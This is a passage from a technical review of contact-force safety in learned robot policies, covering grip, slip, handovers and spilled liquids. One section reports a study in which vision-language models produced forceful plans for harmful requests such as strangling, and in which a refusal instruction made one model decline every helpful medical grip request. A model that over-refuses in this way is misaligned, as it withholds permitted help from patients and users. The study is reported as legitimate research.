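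This arrangement sensibly keeps the slow model out of the urgent part of the response, but it does not cap the force. Zhang, Huang and colleagues set the range of the factor by experience, and even at the lowest factor, the force grows as the target moves farther past the obstacle. An arm with a stiffness of 160 newtons per metre reaches 30 newtons when the target is 19 centimetres past the obstacle.

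Another problem for people nearby is that the prompt makes the arm stiffest in free motion, when the model predicts no contact, so an unexpected collision with a person would probably happen while the arm is stiffest. The fast loop can soften the arm only after the force has risen, and only if the sensor registers the contact. In the simulations the sensor is at the wrist, so it would not detect the robot's forearm pressing against someone's shoulder.

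The main test used eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg, plugging in a charger, opening drawers and putting a mug in a microwave. Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran three existing policies with and without the adaptor. They stopped a run and counted it as a failure if the contact force exceeded 30 newtons in three consecutive readings. Under this rule, the adaptor raised average success from 9.86% to 17.29%. The best result on any task was 54% without the adaptor and 76% with it. Some tasks that had always failed sometimes succeeded with the adaptor.

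The relative gain is large, but more than four in five runs still failed. The paper attributes the remaining failures mostly to slipping and slight misalignment instead of excessive force. If that is right, the adaptor made failures gentler as well as less frequent, and the gentler failures would matter more for safety than the success rate. But the paper doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred, so readers cannot check how much gentler the failures became.

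Evidence from real hardware is more limited. A Franka arm pushed a 3-kilogram box and wiped a whiteboard, using a policy trained on 50 demonstrations of each task. The results are mainly traces of stiffness and force over time. Stiffness stayed between 400 and 600 newtons per metre for wiping and between 800 and 1,000 for pushing, and the force curves show no abrupt spikes. There are no success rates for these two tasks and no comparison runs without the adaptor.

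The 30-newton threshold is a task limit meant to prevent damage to the robot and the objects. It is lower than every force limit in ISO's table, the lowest of which is 65 newtons for the face, but it is not a safe limit for people because a fork can exceed the pressure limit on a hand at 5 newtons. Requiring three consecutive readings also filters out brief spikes, which can include a blow to a person.

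### Feeding force into the policy

Changing the controller leaves the policy unaware of the contact, so many researchers have added force readings to the policy's inputs.

*ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the force in three directions and the torque about three axes to π0's inputs. The arm estimates these without a separate wrist sensor. The policy also receives the instruction, the gripper's position and images from two cameras, and it still outputs positions. A mixture of experts, which is a set of small networks, combines the force with the visual information, and a gate chooses which network processes each piece of this information. This lets the policy rely on vision while reaching and on force while pushing a plug into a socket.

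Across five tasks, including inserting plugs and peeling cucumbers, the average success rate was 60.5%, against 37.3% for π0 without force. Adding the force readings directly to π0's other inputs gave only 40.2%. Where force enters the network also matters. In one comparison, putting a mixture of experts after the vision-language model gave 80% success, while putting it before the model reduced success to zero because it disturbed the representations the model had learned from images and text.

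Giving π0 raw force readings lowered its average success rate from 39% to 32% with unfamiliar objects and conditions. A force sensor therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will respond sensibly to force, so an integrator has to test how the policy responds.

*FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the policy into a slow path and a fast path because force changes faster than a large model can process images. The slow path is a vision-language model that takes in the images, the instruction and recent forces, and predicts how much the force will vary during the next chunk of actions. The fast path is a smaller network that computes the movements from this information and the latest force readings. If the slow path predicts steady force, the fast path runs once per cycle, and the policy updates its actions 13.5 times a second. If it predicts large changes, the fast path runs up to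 four times per cycle, which raises the update rate to as much as 25.8 times a second.

On five real tasks, FAVLA succeeded in 88.8% of runs on average, 19.2 percentage points more than ForceVLA trained on the same data. Li, Tang and colleagues also measured the peak force in each run on two of the tasks. FAVLA's peak force averaged 7.6 newtons when fitting a gear, compared with 10.9 for ForceVLA and 12.5 for π0. When tipping a cardboard box upright, FAVLA averaged 10.9 newtons, compared with 12.6 for ForceVLA and 12.8 for π0.

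Their tests with parts removed suggest where the reduction came from. Training the policy to predict force raised success on the gear task but increased peak force from 12.5 to 13.6 newtons. Adding the faster updates lowered it to 12.0. The largest drop, to 7.6, came from letting the network adjust how much weight it gives to force at each stage. Li, Tang and colleagues observed that the arm then positioned the gear more accurately and collided with the base less. Much of the reduction may therefore reflect better aim rather than a softer response to collisions, and better aim does not help a person who moves into the arm's path.

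The fast path has a similar limitation. It updates more often when the slow path predicts a change in force, such as just before a plug meets a socket. The policy gets no such warning when someone reaches in unexpectedly, so the arm may be updating at its slower rate when it touches them. Even at the faster rate, updates are 39 milliseconds apart, about twice as long as the force on a resting hand takes to peak.

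Peak forces also rose in unfamiliar conditions. With a smaller gear than in training, FAVLA's peak force averaged 13.6 newtons and its success rate was 60%. All these figures are averages over runs, but ISO's limits apply to every contact, so a policy with a low average could still exceed a limit in one run out of a hundred.

### Letting the policy command force

A policy that senses force but outputs positions can influence force only indirectly. In *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026; published at CVPR as *Foca-VLA*), the policy outputs a desired force along with each change in position, and a hybrid controller carries out both. A wrist sensor measures the force, and the policy receives a short text identifying the current step of the task. The policy runs 15 times a second.

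Some researchers argue that a policy can set where a position-controlled arm goes but not how hard it presses, because the object's stiffness determines the force. A second set of outputs only partly removes this restriction, because no controller can set both position and force in the same direction against a rigid surface. The policy therefore has to recognise which one matters and give up control of the other.

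In 20 trials of each of five tasks, the policy succeeded 66% of the time on average, against 35% for ForceVLA, 31% for π0.5 and 18% for π0. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues also changed the scene during some runs. When they lowered the base under a bottle that the arm was about to press, the arm followed it down and completed the press. When they turned a vase during wiping, the arm slid along the new surface, while other policies kept to their old path and often overloaded the arm. The team counted overloads as failures but did not report peak forces. An overload means the robot reached its own limit, which may be far above what a person can bear.

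*Force Policy* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) gives force control to a separate network. A vision policy runs five times a second and moves the arm through free space. Once the arm makes a contact that the task needs, a force policy takes over and runs 50 times a second. It outputs a movement, a desired force, and the directions in which the hybrid controller should regulate force.

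To train it, Fang and colleagues had to work out those directions from demonstrations. In ideal frictionless wiping, the hand pushes straight down and moves sideways, so force and motion are perpendicular. In practice, friction adds a sideways force, and objects bend, which adds movement in the direction of the push. They prompted a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to pick which effect dominates in the task, then subtracted that effect from the recorded data. When they instead used the direction of the measured force alone, success at scraping off a glued sticker fell from 90% to 50%.

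Force Policy was tested on three tasks that need very different forces. Tipping a box upright against a heavy object takes about 15 newtons, scraping off a glued sticker about 35, and plugging in an electric car charger about 160. Force Policy succeeded in 95%, 90% and 65% of trials, while the best of six other policies reached 62.5%, 20% and 10%. On the sticker task, only Force Policy closely followed the forces in the demonstrations.

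A body limit cannot always serve as the robot's force limit. Plugging in the charger, for example, takes more than the 140 newtons that ISO allows on a clamped hand, so a controller capped at 140 could not insert the plug. Raising the cap to 160 newtons could let the arm exceed the limit on fingers caught between plug and socket. The integrator therefore has to keep hands out of that gap by other means, such as a guard or a stop when someone comes near.

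Force Policy's handling of unexpected contact also suits parts better than people. The force policy determines which contacts call for force control. Unintended contacts do not activate force control, so the vision policy continues to control the robot and a light bump does not interrupt the task. However, if the robot bumps a person's arm, it remains under position control in every direction, with a policy that updates every 200 milliseconds and does not use the force reading.

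The table compares how the four systems, all of which control real arms, sense and command force. The last column lists what each system's developers report about force.

| System | Force reading | Output | Updates per second | Demonstrations | Operator's controls | Reported forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceVLA | Estimated by the arm | Positions | – | 244 for five tasks | Virtual-reality headset and controllers | Mainly success rates |
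| FAVLA | Wrist sensor | Changes in position | 13.5 to 25.8 | 310 for five tasks | 3D mouse, with force played as sound | Average peaks of 7.6 and 10.9 N |
| ForceVLA2 | Wrist sensor | Changes in position, and forces | 15 | 1,000 for five tasks | Hand-held replica arm with force feedback | Overloads, without peak values |
| Force Policy | Wrist sensor | Movements, forces and their directions | 5 (vision) and 50 (force) | 150 for three tasks | Second arm with force feedback | Task forces of about 15, 35 and 160 N |

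ForceVLA's success rate varied widely between laboratories, each of which used different tasks and training data. It was 60.5% in its developers' own tests, about 70% in the FAVLA tests and 35% in the ForceVLA2 tests. In the Force Policy tests, ForceVLA tipped the box in 30% of trials and never plugged in the charger or removed a sticker. Forces measured on one installation probably transfer no better to another, so an integrator should measure them again.

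Most of these systems measure force at the wrist. About half of the 53 systems that Shan and colleagues reviewed use tactile sensors instead, usually on the fingertips. Some of these sensors use a camera behind a soft gel pad to film how the pad deforms, and others use a grid of small pressure sensors. Both types show where contact occurs and how the pressure is distributed, which a wrist sensor cannot do. In principle, this could help a policy distinguish a fingertip from a cup handle. But the sensors register only what touches the pad, and a person is just as likely to touch the back of the gripper or the robot's forearm. Only four of the 53 systems combine touch with a force or torque sensor.

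### What demonstrations teach about force

A recorded position specifies a contact force only together with the arm's stiffness. Suppose an operator wipes a board by steering the arm's target 5 centimetres behind the surface. If the computer records the arm's actual position, the path stops at the board and doesn't show how hard the arm pressed. If it records the target, the policy can learn to press, but the force will be right only at the original stiffness. If the arm pressed with 40 newtons at a training stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, it will press with only 8 newtons at 160 newtons per metre, which may be too little to remove the ink. An integrator who softens the controller after training to protect people therefore also changes how the policy does its task, and needs to retest both safety and task performance.

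Operators also may not be able to feel how hard the arm is pressing. Yu and colleagues' operators used a virtual-reality headset and hand-held controllers, which can vibrate but cannot push back. An operator who sees a plug resting against a socket cannot easily tell whether the arm is pressing with 5 newtons or 50. If attempts at both forces succeed, both go into the training data as good examples. The policy then learns from recorded forces that the operator did not choose deliberately.

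Li, Tang and colleagues dealt with this by turning force into sound. Each of the six force and torque readings had a tone at its own pitch, which became louder as the reading rose. The operators of ForceVLA2 and Force Policy could feel the contact through the device in their hands. Fang and colleagues also inspected every demonstration and found that the forces stayed within the range each stage of the task required.

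Good demonstrations do not seem to be enough, though. Fang and colleagues collected force-feedback demonstrations for their tasks and trained the competing policies for the same tasks, but those policies still pressed too hard, too weakly or unevenly when scraping the glued sticker. An explicit force output and a controller to carry it out also appear to matter. None of the four studies compared the same policy trained with and without force feedback for the operator, so the size of the feedback's effect remains unknown.

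Even operators who can feel the contact forces demonstrate only the contacts that the task needs. Their data can teach a policy how hard to press a bottle, but it contains no example of what to do when a hand is on the bottle. The policy may therefore treat the hand as it would the bottle. ForceVLA2's arm followed a sinking bottle down to keep pressing on it, which is correct for a bottle. If the arm were pressing on someone's hand, the same response would keep it pressing as they tried to pull the hand away.

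### Parts and tools, but not people

Almost all of this evidence concerns parts and tools. Shan and colleagues sorted the experiments in the 53 systems they examined into 21 types of task, none of which is contact with a person. Inserting one part into another appears in 26 systems, wiping in 18, and picking up and placing objects in 13. Shan and colleagues also call for benchmarks that measure force safety and recovery from disturbances.

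Some of the findings should carry over to people. Stiffness, distance and force are related in the same way whatever the arm touches, so low stiffness limits the force on a clamped hand as reliably as it limits the force on a gear. The evidence for learned force responses is much less transferable. The policies learn these responses from a few hundred demonstrations with particular objects and trigger them when the contact resembles the training data, but contact with a person's sleeve or shoulder does not resemble that data.

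Force Policy, the fastest of the four at 50 updates a second, has about one update before the force on a resting hand peaks. The policy can help end a clamping contact, but it reacts too slowly to soften the initial blow, so that protection has to come from speed limits and the controller.

A few researchers have studied models that choose forces for contact with the human body, though so far without a robot touching anyone. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025), Xie, Rice and Correll showed three general vision-language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) a scene and asked for a force, a torque and a duration. The requests covered three helpful tasks (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck) and three harmful ones (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone).

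Without an added safeguard, the models returned a forceful plan for 53% of the harmful requests and 50% of the helpful ones. Xie and colleagues then added Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and told the models to stop if they might violate it. This cut forceful plans to 19% for harmful requests, but also to 39% for helpful ones. In a second test, the models chose how hard to grip a wrist or neck. The safeguard cut harmful grips from 67% to 1.7%, but it also cut helpful ones, such as checking a swollen wrist for a fracture, from 91% to 45%.

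In the grip test, Claude went from answering 73% of the helpful requests to none, while GPT-4.1 mini still answered all of them. Newer models or a more careful instruction might do better, as Xie and colleagues deliberately chose a simple instruction. They also counted a plan as helpful if its force was large enough, without checking whether it would help the patient, so a plan to set a wrist with far too much force would have counted.

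A refusal rule makes the model decide only whether to act, so it cannot distinguish a massage from an injury when the two differ only in how hard the robot presses and where. A force limit in the controller can, at least for blunt contact, and it applies even when the model misjudges the request. Similarly, engineers can let a language model choose the arm's stiffness within a range, provided that they have tested the arm at the stiff end of that range and the model cannot change the limits.

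## Slipping grasps, dropped objects and handovers

Limits on contact force keep an arm from pressing too hard on a person. A gripper carrying objects near people also needs a minimum grip force, because a dropped object can injure someone below.

### How hard a gripper has to squeeze

Suppose two fingers hold a mug from opposite sides, and each presses with a force N. Friction at each finger can carry at most μN, where μ is now the friction coefficient between finger and mug. (In the collision formula, the same letter stood for the reduced mass.) The two fingers together have to carry the mug's weight and supply any upward acceleration a, so

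N ≥ m(g + a)/(2μ)

where m is the mug's mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 0.4-kilogram mug needs 3.9 newtons from each finger at rest and 5.9 newtons while the arm accelerates it upwards at 5 metres per second squared. If the mug is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, it needs 9.8 newtons at rest and 14.8 while accelerating. A wet mug can look just like a dry one to a camera, so a policy that has learned to grip dry mugs with 6 newtons may well drop a wet one.

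The formula covers only straight sliding, but an object can also rotate out of the grip. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) counts both kinds of slip among the major causes of failed grasps. The minimum force needed in practice can therefore be much higher than the formula predicts. For a potato chip weighing a few grams, the formula gives a few hundredths of a newton. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (Kang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that holding a chip securely takes at least 0.9 newtons, and that the chip cracks above 1.8 newtons. The range is 2 to 5 newtons for tofu and 1 to 3 newtons for a small bag of milk.

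Many commercial grippers cannot squeeze that gently. Kang and colleagues list a minimum grip force of 30 newtons for the Franka Hand and 20 for the Robotiq 2F-85. Either gripper would hold the wet mug easily but crush the tofu. The Robotiq can also apply up to 235 newtons, well above ISO's limit of 140 for a clamped hand, so a finger caught between its jaws needs protection.

Learned policies make little use of the range of grip force they have. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) ran public VLAs in simulation, recorded each grasp, and calculated afterwards whether the force would have damaged the object. On one of its two simulated platforms, the policies completed 48.3% of runs with the more delicate objects, but only 13.5% of runs were completed with the object intact. The figures were 45.0% and 0.8% for eggs, and 33.3% and 3.3% for paper cups. Crushing a cup of coffee is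 also a hazard because the coffee can spill.

Park and colleagues found that the gripper commands clustered near fully open and fully closed, whatever the object. They point to training data that often records the gripper only as open or closed. When they retrained one policy with a suitable closing position for each object, successes that left the object intact rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but total successes fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. The damage figures still need checking against real objects, and the benchmark does not assess damage from drops.

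On real hardware, a policy grasps more reliably when it commands grip force directly than when it commands finger position. Kang and colleagues built a gripper that can apply as little as 0.45 newtons and tested it on six delicate tasks. They counted a grasp as stable if the object did not slip, fall, deform too much or break. In their best system, a small network uses touch and a wrist camera to set the grip while a slower policy moves the arm. This system achieved stable grasps in 59.4% of runs when it commanded force, compared with 36.1% when it commanded finger position.

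### What a dropped mug can do

An object that falls from height h lands with energy mgh. The 0.4-kilogram mug, falling from a table 75 centimetres high, hits the floor at 3.8 metres per second with 2.9 joules of energy. The fall takes 0.39 seconds, about half of π0.7's longest reaction delay, so the mug may hit the floor before the policy has detected the drop.

ISO's limits apply to contact with robots, but the spring model behind them gives a rough idea of the harm a dropped object could do. A hand can absorb about 0.5 joules before the force reaches the transient limit of 280 newtons. A fall of 13 centimetres onto a resting hand gives the mug that much energy. A 30-centimetre fall onto someone's thigh would produce about 340 newtons, which is below the transient limit of 440. ISO lists no limit for the foot, which is the most likely target beneath a table edge. These figures also leave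 out the mug's rim, which concentrates the force, and any hot contents.

A dropped object's energy is proportional to its mass and the height it falls, so an integrator can reduce that energy without improving the grasp. Carrying a mug 10 centimetres above the table instead of 40 cuts the energy of a drop onto the table by three quarters. Routing the arm away from people's laps and heads also helps, whatever causes the drop.

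### Detecting a failed grasp

The easiest way to detect a failed or lost grasp is to measure the distance between the fingers. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a system that detects an empty grasp when the fingers close completely. It also raises an alarm if the gripper rises while the object stays where it was, or if the fingers snap shut while the arm is moving, though this last signal comes after the object has left the gripper. Finger distance is also unreliable for a napkin or a thin plate, which leaves the gripper almost closed even when the grasp is good.

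The gripper's motor provides another signal. When the fingers meet an object, the current changes and the fingers lag behind their commanded position. The system in *MIM-VLA* (2026) closes the gripper slowly until both signs indicate contact, then lets a learned policy hold the object for ten seconds. The system picked up, held and released familiar breakable objects without damage in 50% of trials, and an unfamiliar raw egg in 6 of 20. The test counted drops and breakages together as failures.

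A wrist sensor can detect a failed grasp because the object's weight is missing. Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, noticed that VLAs often continue to the destination after a failed grasp, as if they were holding the object. They suggest that the policy relies too much on the arm's position, which looks the same in a successful run. If the force is near zero while the gripper is commanded to hold, their controller treats the grasp as failed and switches to a separate policy trained to try again.

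On a real arm with a vacuum gripper, the controller raised π0.5's average success rate from 48.3% to 70.0%. In simulation, another policy succeeded in 87.6% of runs with the full controller. Success fell to 74.3% when the controller ignored force, and to 80.1% when it used force but not the gripper command, because it then classified deliberate releases as failures. Peng and colleagues do not report how long detection took or how often objects fell.

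Without such help, policies rarely recover. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 recovered from 31% of mid-task failures and ACT, a smaller policy, from 6%. Automatic retries also create a hazard near people. If a cup lands beside a guest, the guest will probably reach for it, and the retry sends the gripper to the same place. The robot should check that nobody is reaching in before retrying.

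### Catching a slip in time

To prevent a drop, the robot must detect the slip while the object is still between its fingers. An object would slide the 2 centimetres from the middle of a finger pad to its edge in 64 milliseconds if there were no friction, or in 143 milliseconds if friction still carried 80% of the object's weight.

Zhang and Deng report that people normally grip objects slightly harder than necessary and tighten further by reflex about 74 milliseconds after a tiny slip. Numbing the fingertips delays and weakens this response, which suggests that it depends mainly on touch.

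Robots can detect slip with gel-pad touch sensors that use cameras, but these typically deliver only 20 to 60 images a second and do worse on smooth or unfamiliar objects. Vibration sensors respond faster but also pick up the arm's own movements. *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined a pressure grid read 240 times a second with a vibration sensor read 8,000 times a second. The team works at the chip maker Analog Devices and developed the sensor.

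To measure the detection delay, Jian and colleagues clamped objects to a machine that pulled them through the gripper at 2 to 18 millimetres a second. They counted a slip as starting once the object had moved 0.07 millimetres. The system detected 76% of slips within 23.1 milliseconds, including computation time. Most of the long delays occurred at the slowest speed. These delays matter less for drops because a falling object soon moves faster than that.

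In a separate test, four people pulled ten unfamiliar objects out of a robot hand in 100 trials. The hand tightened its grip when it detected a slip, and reached peak force about 50 milliseconds later. It detected every slip and kept hold of the object in 95 trials. In the other five, the object was near the edge of a fingertip and the tightening fingers pushed it out. This is strong evidence that the reflex works, but no learned policy was moving the arm, and Jian and colleagues have not yet measured how the reflex performs during manipulation.

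A robot can detect a slip quickly and still respond too late. *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) reports a detection delay of 20 milliseconds in controlled trials, but delays in data transmission raised the total response time to between 100 and 400 milliseconds in live use. The mug from the earlier example would hit the floor in less than 400 milliseconds. An integrator should therefore measure the time from the start of the slip to the increase in grip force, with all the robot's software running.

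False alarms are also a risk, because if each one tightens the grip, a fragile cup could break. On unfamiliar objects, Jian and colleagues' detector wrongly reported slip in 1.57% of readings, or almost four times a second on average at 240 readings a second. The test deliberately included confusing changes of grip, and the hand trials produced no false alarms, so they may be rarer in normal use. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTH*, point out that researchers usually score the detector and not the force it triggers. In their test on a thin shell, a simple reflex that kept increasing the grip left a permanent dent. A controller with a bounded correction peaked at one twenty-ninth of the force and left the shell intact.

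The grip reflex therefore belongs in a fast layer below the policy, with its own upper limit on force. When Kang and colleagues slowed their grip network to five updates a second, stable grasps fell from 60.0% to 26.7% on three tasks. *TactileReflex* (2026) describes a layer that prevents slips, releases objects and protects against squeezing too hard. It updates about 12 times a second, or every 83 milliseconds, which is longer than the 64 milliseconds available in the worst case. Its developers leave integration with VLAs to future work.

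None of these studies reports both the detection delay and the drop rate of a learned policy carrying objects, so an integrator cannot yet look up how many drops a faster slip detector would prevent.

### Safety filters for objects in a robot hand

The best published counts of drops come from a harder task, in which a robot hand turns and shifts an object between its fingers. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint hand to do this with a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck. One version of the policy received the object's exact position from a motion-capture system, and the other used a depth camera on the wrist, which is closer to what a robot in a café would have.

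They then added a safety filter, a component that changes a policy's commands to respect a limit, in this case not dropping the object. Their residual filter adds a small correction δ to the policy's command at every step, 20 times a second. During training in simulation, it earned a reward of

r = 1/(1 + w‖δ‖²/n)

for each step until the object fell, where n is the number of joints. The reward is highest when the filter changes nothing, but it stops altogether after a drop. Operators can adjust the weight w after training. A large w keeps the hand close to the original policy, and w = 0 lets the filter intervene freely.

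Reachability-based filters instead learn to predict whether an action will lead to a drop. A network called a critic estimates a safety value Q(x, u) for taking action u in state x, and a fallback policy supplies the action that the critic rates safest. One variant switches to the fallback when the critic predicts a drop. A smoother variant looks for the action closest to the original one that satisfies

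Q(x, u) ≥ β Q(x, u_safe)

where u_safe is the fallback action and β sets how early the filter intervenes. Both variants depend on the critic recognising danger in advance, whereas the residual filter can adjust every action slightly without making that judgement explicitly.

Chuang and colleagues compared the two approaches only in simulation, with the rubber duck. Without a filter, the hand dropped the duck in 9.1% of attempts and reached 92.1% of its target positions. With the residual filter, it dropped the duck in 4.5% of attempts and reached 91.3% of the targets. The smoother reachability filter gave a similar drop rate of 4.8%, but the hand reached only 82.0% of the targets. With the switching variant, the hand reached 79.3% and still dropped the duck in 8.2% of attempts.

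On the real hand, they tested only the residual filter, at w = 0.5. Each figure in the table is out of 300 attempts.

| Object | Position measured by | Drops without filter | Drops with filter | Targets reached without filter | Targets reached with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | Motion capture | 2 | 0 | 297 | 292 |
| Rubber duck | Motion capture | 7 | 2 | 291 | 262 |
| Knife | Motion capture | 4 | 1 | 288 | 281 |
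| Wineglass | Motion capture | 3 | 1 | 266 | 263 |
| Lightbulb | Wrist camera | 3 | 0 | 284 | 278 |
| Rubber duck | Wrist camera | 12 | 2 | 264 | 233 |
| Knife | Wrist camera | 22 | 4 | 163 | 146 |
| Wineglass | Wrist camera | 51 | 40 | 151 | 143 |

With motion capture, drops decreased from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts. With the wrist camera, they decreased from 88 to 46, and most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass. The camera-based policy sometimes badly misjudged the positions of the knife and wineglass, and a filter that relies on the same camera cannot fully compensate for those errors.

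Chuang and colleagues observed that many drops were hard to anticipate. An object that seemed securely held could suddenly slip after a barely visible change in finger motion, because the outcome depended on fine details of the contact. They suggest this may be why small, constant corrections worked better than waiting for a warning. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison on one simulated object is not enough to establish it.

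The filter also helped under some unfamiliar conditions but not others. When the arm swung the hand around, the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter, compared with 32 without it. When the task was to pick up the duck and stand it upright, success fell from 7 in 10 trials to 3 in 10 with the filter. Each filter works for only one object and one policy, so a café robot would need many of them or a more general version.

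Each attempt lasted ten seconds, so even the best configuration dropped an object about once every 50 minutes. The task was deliberately difficult, and simply carrying a knife should be much safer. Still, a robot should reposition a knife in its hand only when low over a table and away from people, with or without a filter.

### Handing objects over

When a robot hands someone a mug, the mug drops if the robot lets go too early, and the person has to pull against the arm if it lets go too late. A sensor in the robot's wrist can help time the release, because the measured load falls from 3.9 newtons towards zero as the person takes the mug's weight. If the robot lets go at the first small change, the mug can fall when someone only brushes it, but if the robot waits for the load to reach zero, the person has to carry the full weight before the gripper lets go.

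Going by the friction formula, a better method is to loosen the grip as the load falls. When the person carries half the weight of a dry mug, the gripper needs only about 2 newtons per finger, plus a margin, to hold the rest. People also adjust their grip to the load, according to Zhang and Deng. A gripper with a minimum force of 30 newtons cannot grip this lightly. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, it resists a pull of up to 30 newtons and then lets go suddenly, which can jerk a full cup towards the person's chest.

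The release also needs a fast control loop. If a VLA decides when to open the gripper, the person may have to pull for up to three quarters of a second before it responds. Failure detection can make matters worse, because Peng and colleagues' rule would treat a mug taken before the robot has commanded a release as a failed grasp, and the robot would try to grasp it again while the person is holding it. The rule therefore needs an exception for handovers.

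In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied handovers in the opposite direction, where a robot takes small objects such as screws from a person's open palm. They trained a policy in simulation with a reward for reaching the object and a penalty for pressing on the hand with more than 50 newtons. On the real arm, they added a filter that slows the gripper whenever its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules.

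In 360 real trials, most peak forces were below 3 newtons, 95% were below 7, and all were below 10. Mulkana and colleagues report that twelve participants each did three trials with each of five objects in each of two positions, which gives 360. But their statistical tests imply only eight participants. Comparing five objects within the same people should give F(4, 4 × (participants − 1)), which is F(4, 44) for twelve participants. The paper reports F(4, 28), which implies eight. Its comparison of the two positions, F(1, 7), also implies eight. The analysis may have left out four people, but the paper does not mention any exclusions.

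The low forces are encouraging, but the energy cap does not explain them. In ISO's spring model, a gripper at the cap, with the 0.93-kilogram mass that Mulkana and colleagues assume, would hit a free hand with about 130 newtons, well above the 50 newtons they claim the cap guarantees it will stay under. The contact was more likely gentle because the gripper's final approach was slow and the participants, who had been told to be cautious, sometimes moved their hands to help. The sensor also took only 250 readings a second, a quarter of the rate DGUV asks for, so it may have missed the peak of a brief spike in force.

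These trials provide little evidence about how well a robot times its release, because the robot always received the object. A test of robot-to-person handovers would have to record both drops and how hard the person pulls, since reducing one can easily increase the other.

### When the robot stops or loses power

A sudden stop can shake an object loose. If an arm is lowering the mug and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, each finger must press with 7.9 newtons, according to the formula, twice as much as at rest. A grip of 5.9 newtons, enough for normal lifting, would fail during the stop. The integrator should therefore set the grip for the hardest stop the arm can make with the most slippery object it may carry. Fingers that reach under the mug or through its handle are safer still, because they do not rely on friction alone.

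After a protective stop, the gripper should normally keep holding the object, even if the policy commands it to open. The same applies when power fails, but whether the gripper can keep holding then depends on its hardware. A spring or a self-locking screw can keep the fingers closed without electricity. A gripper whose force comes directly from motor torque may go slack, and a vacuum gripper holds only until air leaks in. A valve that seals the suction cup only delays the loss of grip.

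A gripper that stays locked without power would keep squeezing a finger caught in it, so it needs a release that a person can work by hand, ideally while supporting the object. Limiting the maximum grip force makes the conflict between holding the object and protecting the finger much less serious. The wet mug needs about 15 newtons during normal lifting and 20 during the hard stop, while ISO allows 140 on a clamped hand. A gripper capped at 30 newtons could hold the mug through either fault and stay well below that force limit, provided its fingers have no edges narrow enough to exceed the pressure limit.

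The integrator can check this by cutting the power while the gripper holds its heaviest and most slippery load, and timing how long the load stays in the grip. The test should include switching the power back on, because some grippers open and close fully to calibrate themselves at startup, which would drop the load.

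## Spilled liquids and the problem of stopping safely

When a robot arm carrying a mug of tea stops hard, the tea keeps moving and can spill even if the gripper holds the mug firmly. If the tea is hot, it may burn the person the arm stopped to avoid hitting.

### How liquid swings in a cup

When a cup speeds up or slows down sideways, the liquid climbs one wall. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, use a standard model of this. It replaces the liquid with a pendulum hanging inside the cup and assumes that the surface stays at right angles to the pendulum's rod. The slosh angle β is then the angle between the rod and the cup's central axis. In a round cup of radius R, the liquid rises at the wall by

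η = R tan β

The liquid begins to spill when its rise at the cup wall, η, reaches the height of the rim above the resting liquid. A cup with a radius of 40 millimetres and a rim 10 millimetres above the resting liquid begins to spill when tan β = 0.25, or β = 14°.

The pendulum has to swing as fast as the liquid does. For the main wave in a round cup filled to depth h,

ω² = (gξ/R) tanh(ξh/R)

where ω is the frequency in radians per second and ξ ≈ 1.84 is a constant for round containers. The pendulum's length is l = g/ω². If the cup is filled to 60 millimetres, ω is 21 radians per second, so the liquid swings about 3.4 times a second and the pendulum is 22 millimetres long.

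A steady sideways acceleration a tilts the surface by arctan(a/g), so 2.5 metres per second squared brings the tea to the rim. If the acceleration starts suddenly, the liquid overshoots to about twice that tilt, which halves the limit to about 1.2 metres per second squared. Braking sideways at 10 metres per second squared, the rate used earlier for a hard stop, far exceeds both limits.

At low speeds, such a stop is over before the liquid can respond. The liquid then swings up to an angle of roughly vω/g radians, where v is the speed before the stop. This angle is 31° at 0.25 metres per second and 20° at 0.16 metres per second, the speed at which a 10-kilogram arm may touch a resting hand. An arm can therefore move slowly enough to be safe for the hand and still spill the tea by stopping abruptly. The tea stays in this cup only if the speed before the stop is below about 0.11 metres per second.

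Stopping slightly more slowly greatly reduces sloshing. If the arm brakes evenly from 0.25 metres per second over 0.3 seconds, the time the liquid takes to swing back and forth once, the surface tilts to about 10° and is level again when the cup comes to rest. The arm travels less than 4 centimetres while braking. It can also tilt the cup into the acceleration, as a waiter does with a tray, so that the surface stays parallel to the rim.

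Wide containers are harder to carry. A soup bowl with a radius of 80 millimetres, filled to a depth of 50 millimetres with the same 10 millimetres of wall above the liquid, spills at 7° instead of 14°. Its contents swing about 2.2 times a second. These figures ignore damping, and the model becomes inaccurate at large angles, but they show that an open container tolerates little disturbance.

### Why learned policies spill

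A learned policy can disturb the liquid even when it does its task correctly. Zhang and Deng explain that a new action chunk need not match the one the robot is still carrying out, so the arm's speed can jump where two chunks meet. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that these jumps occur even when the robot waits for each new chunk, and get worse when it keeps moving while the next chunk is computed.

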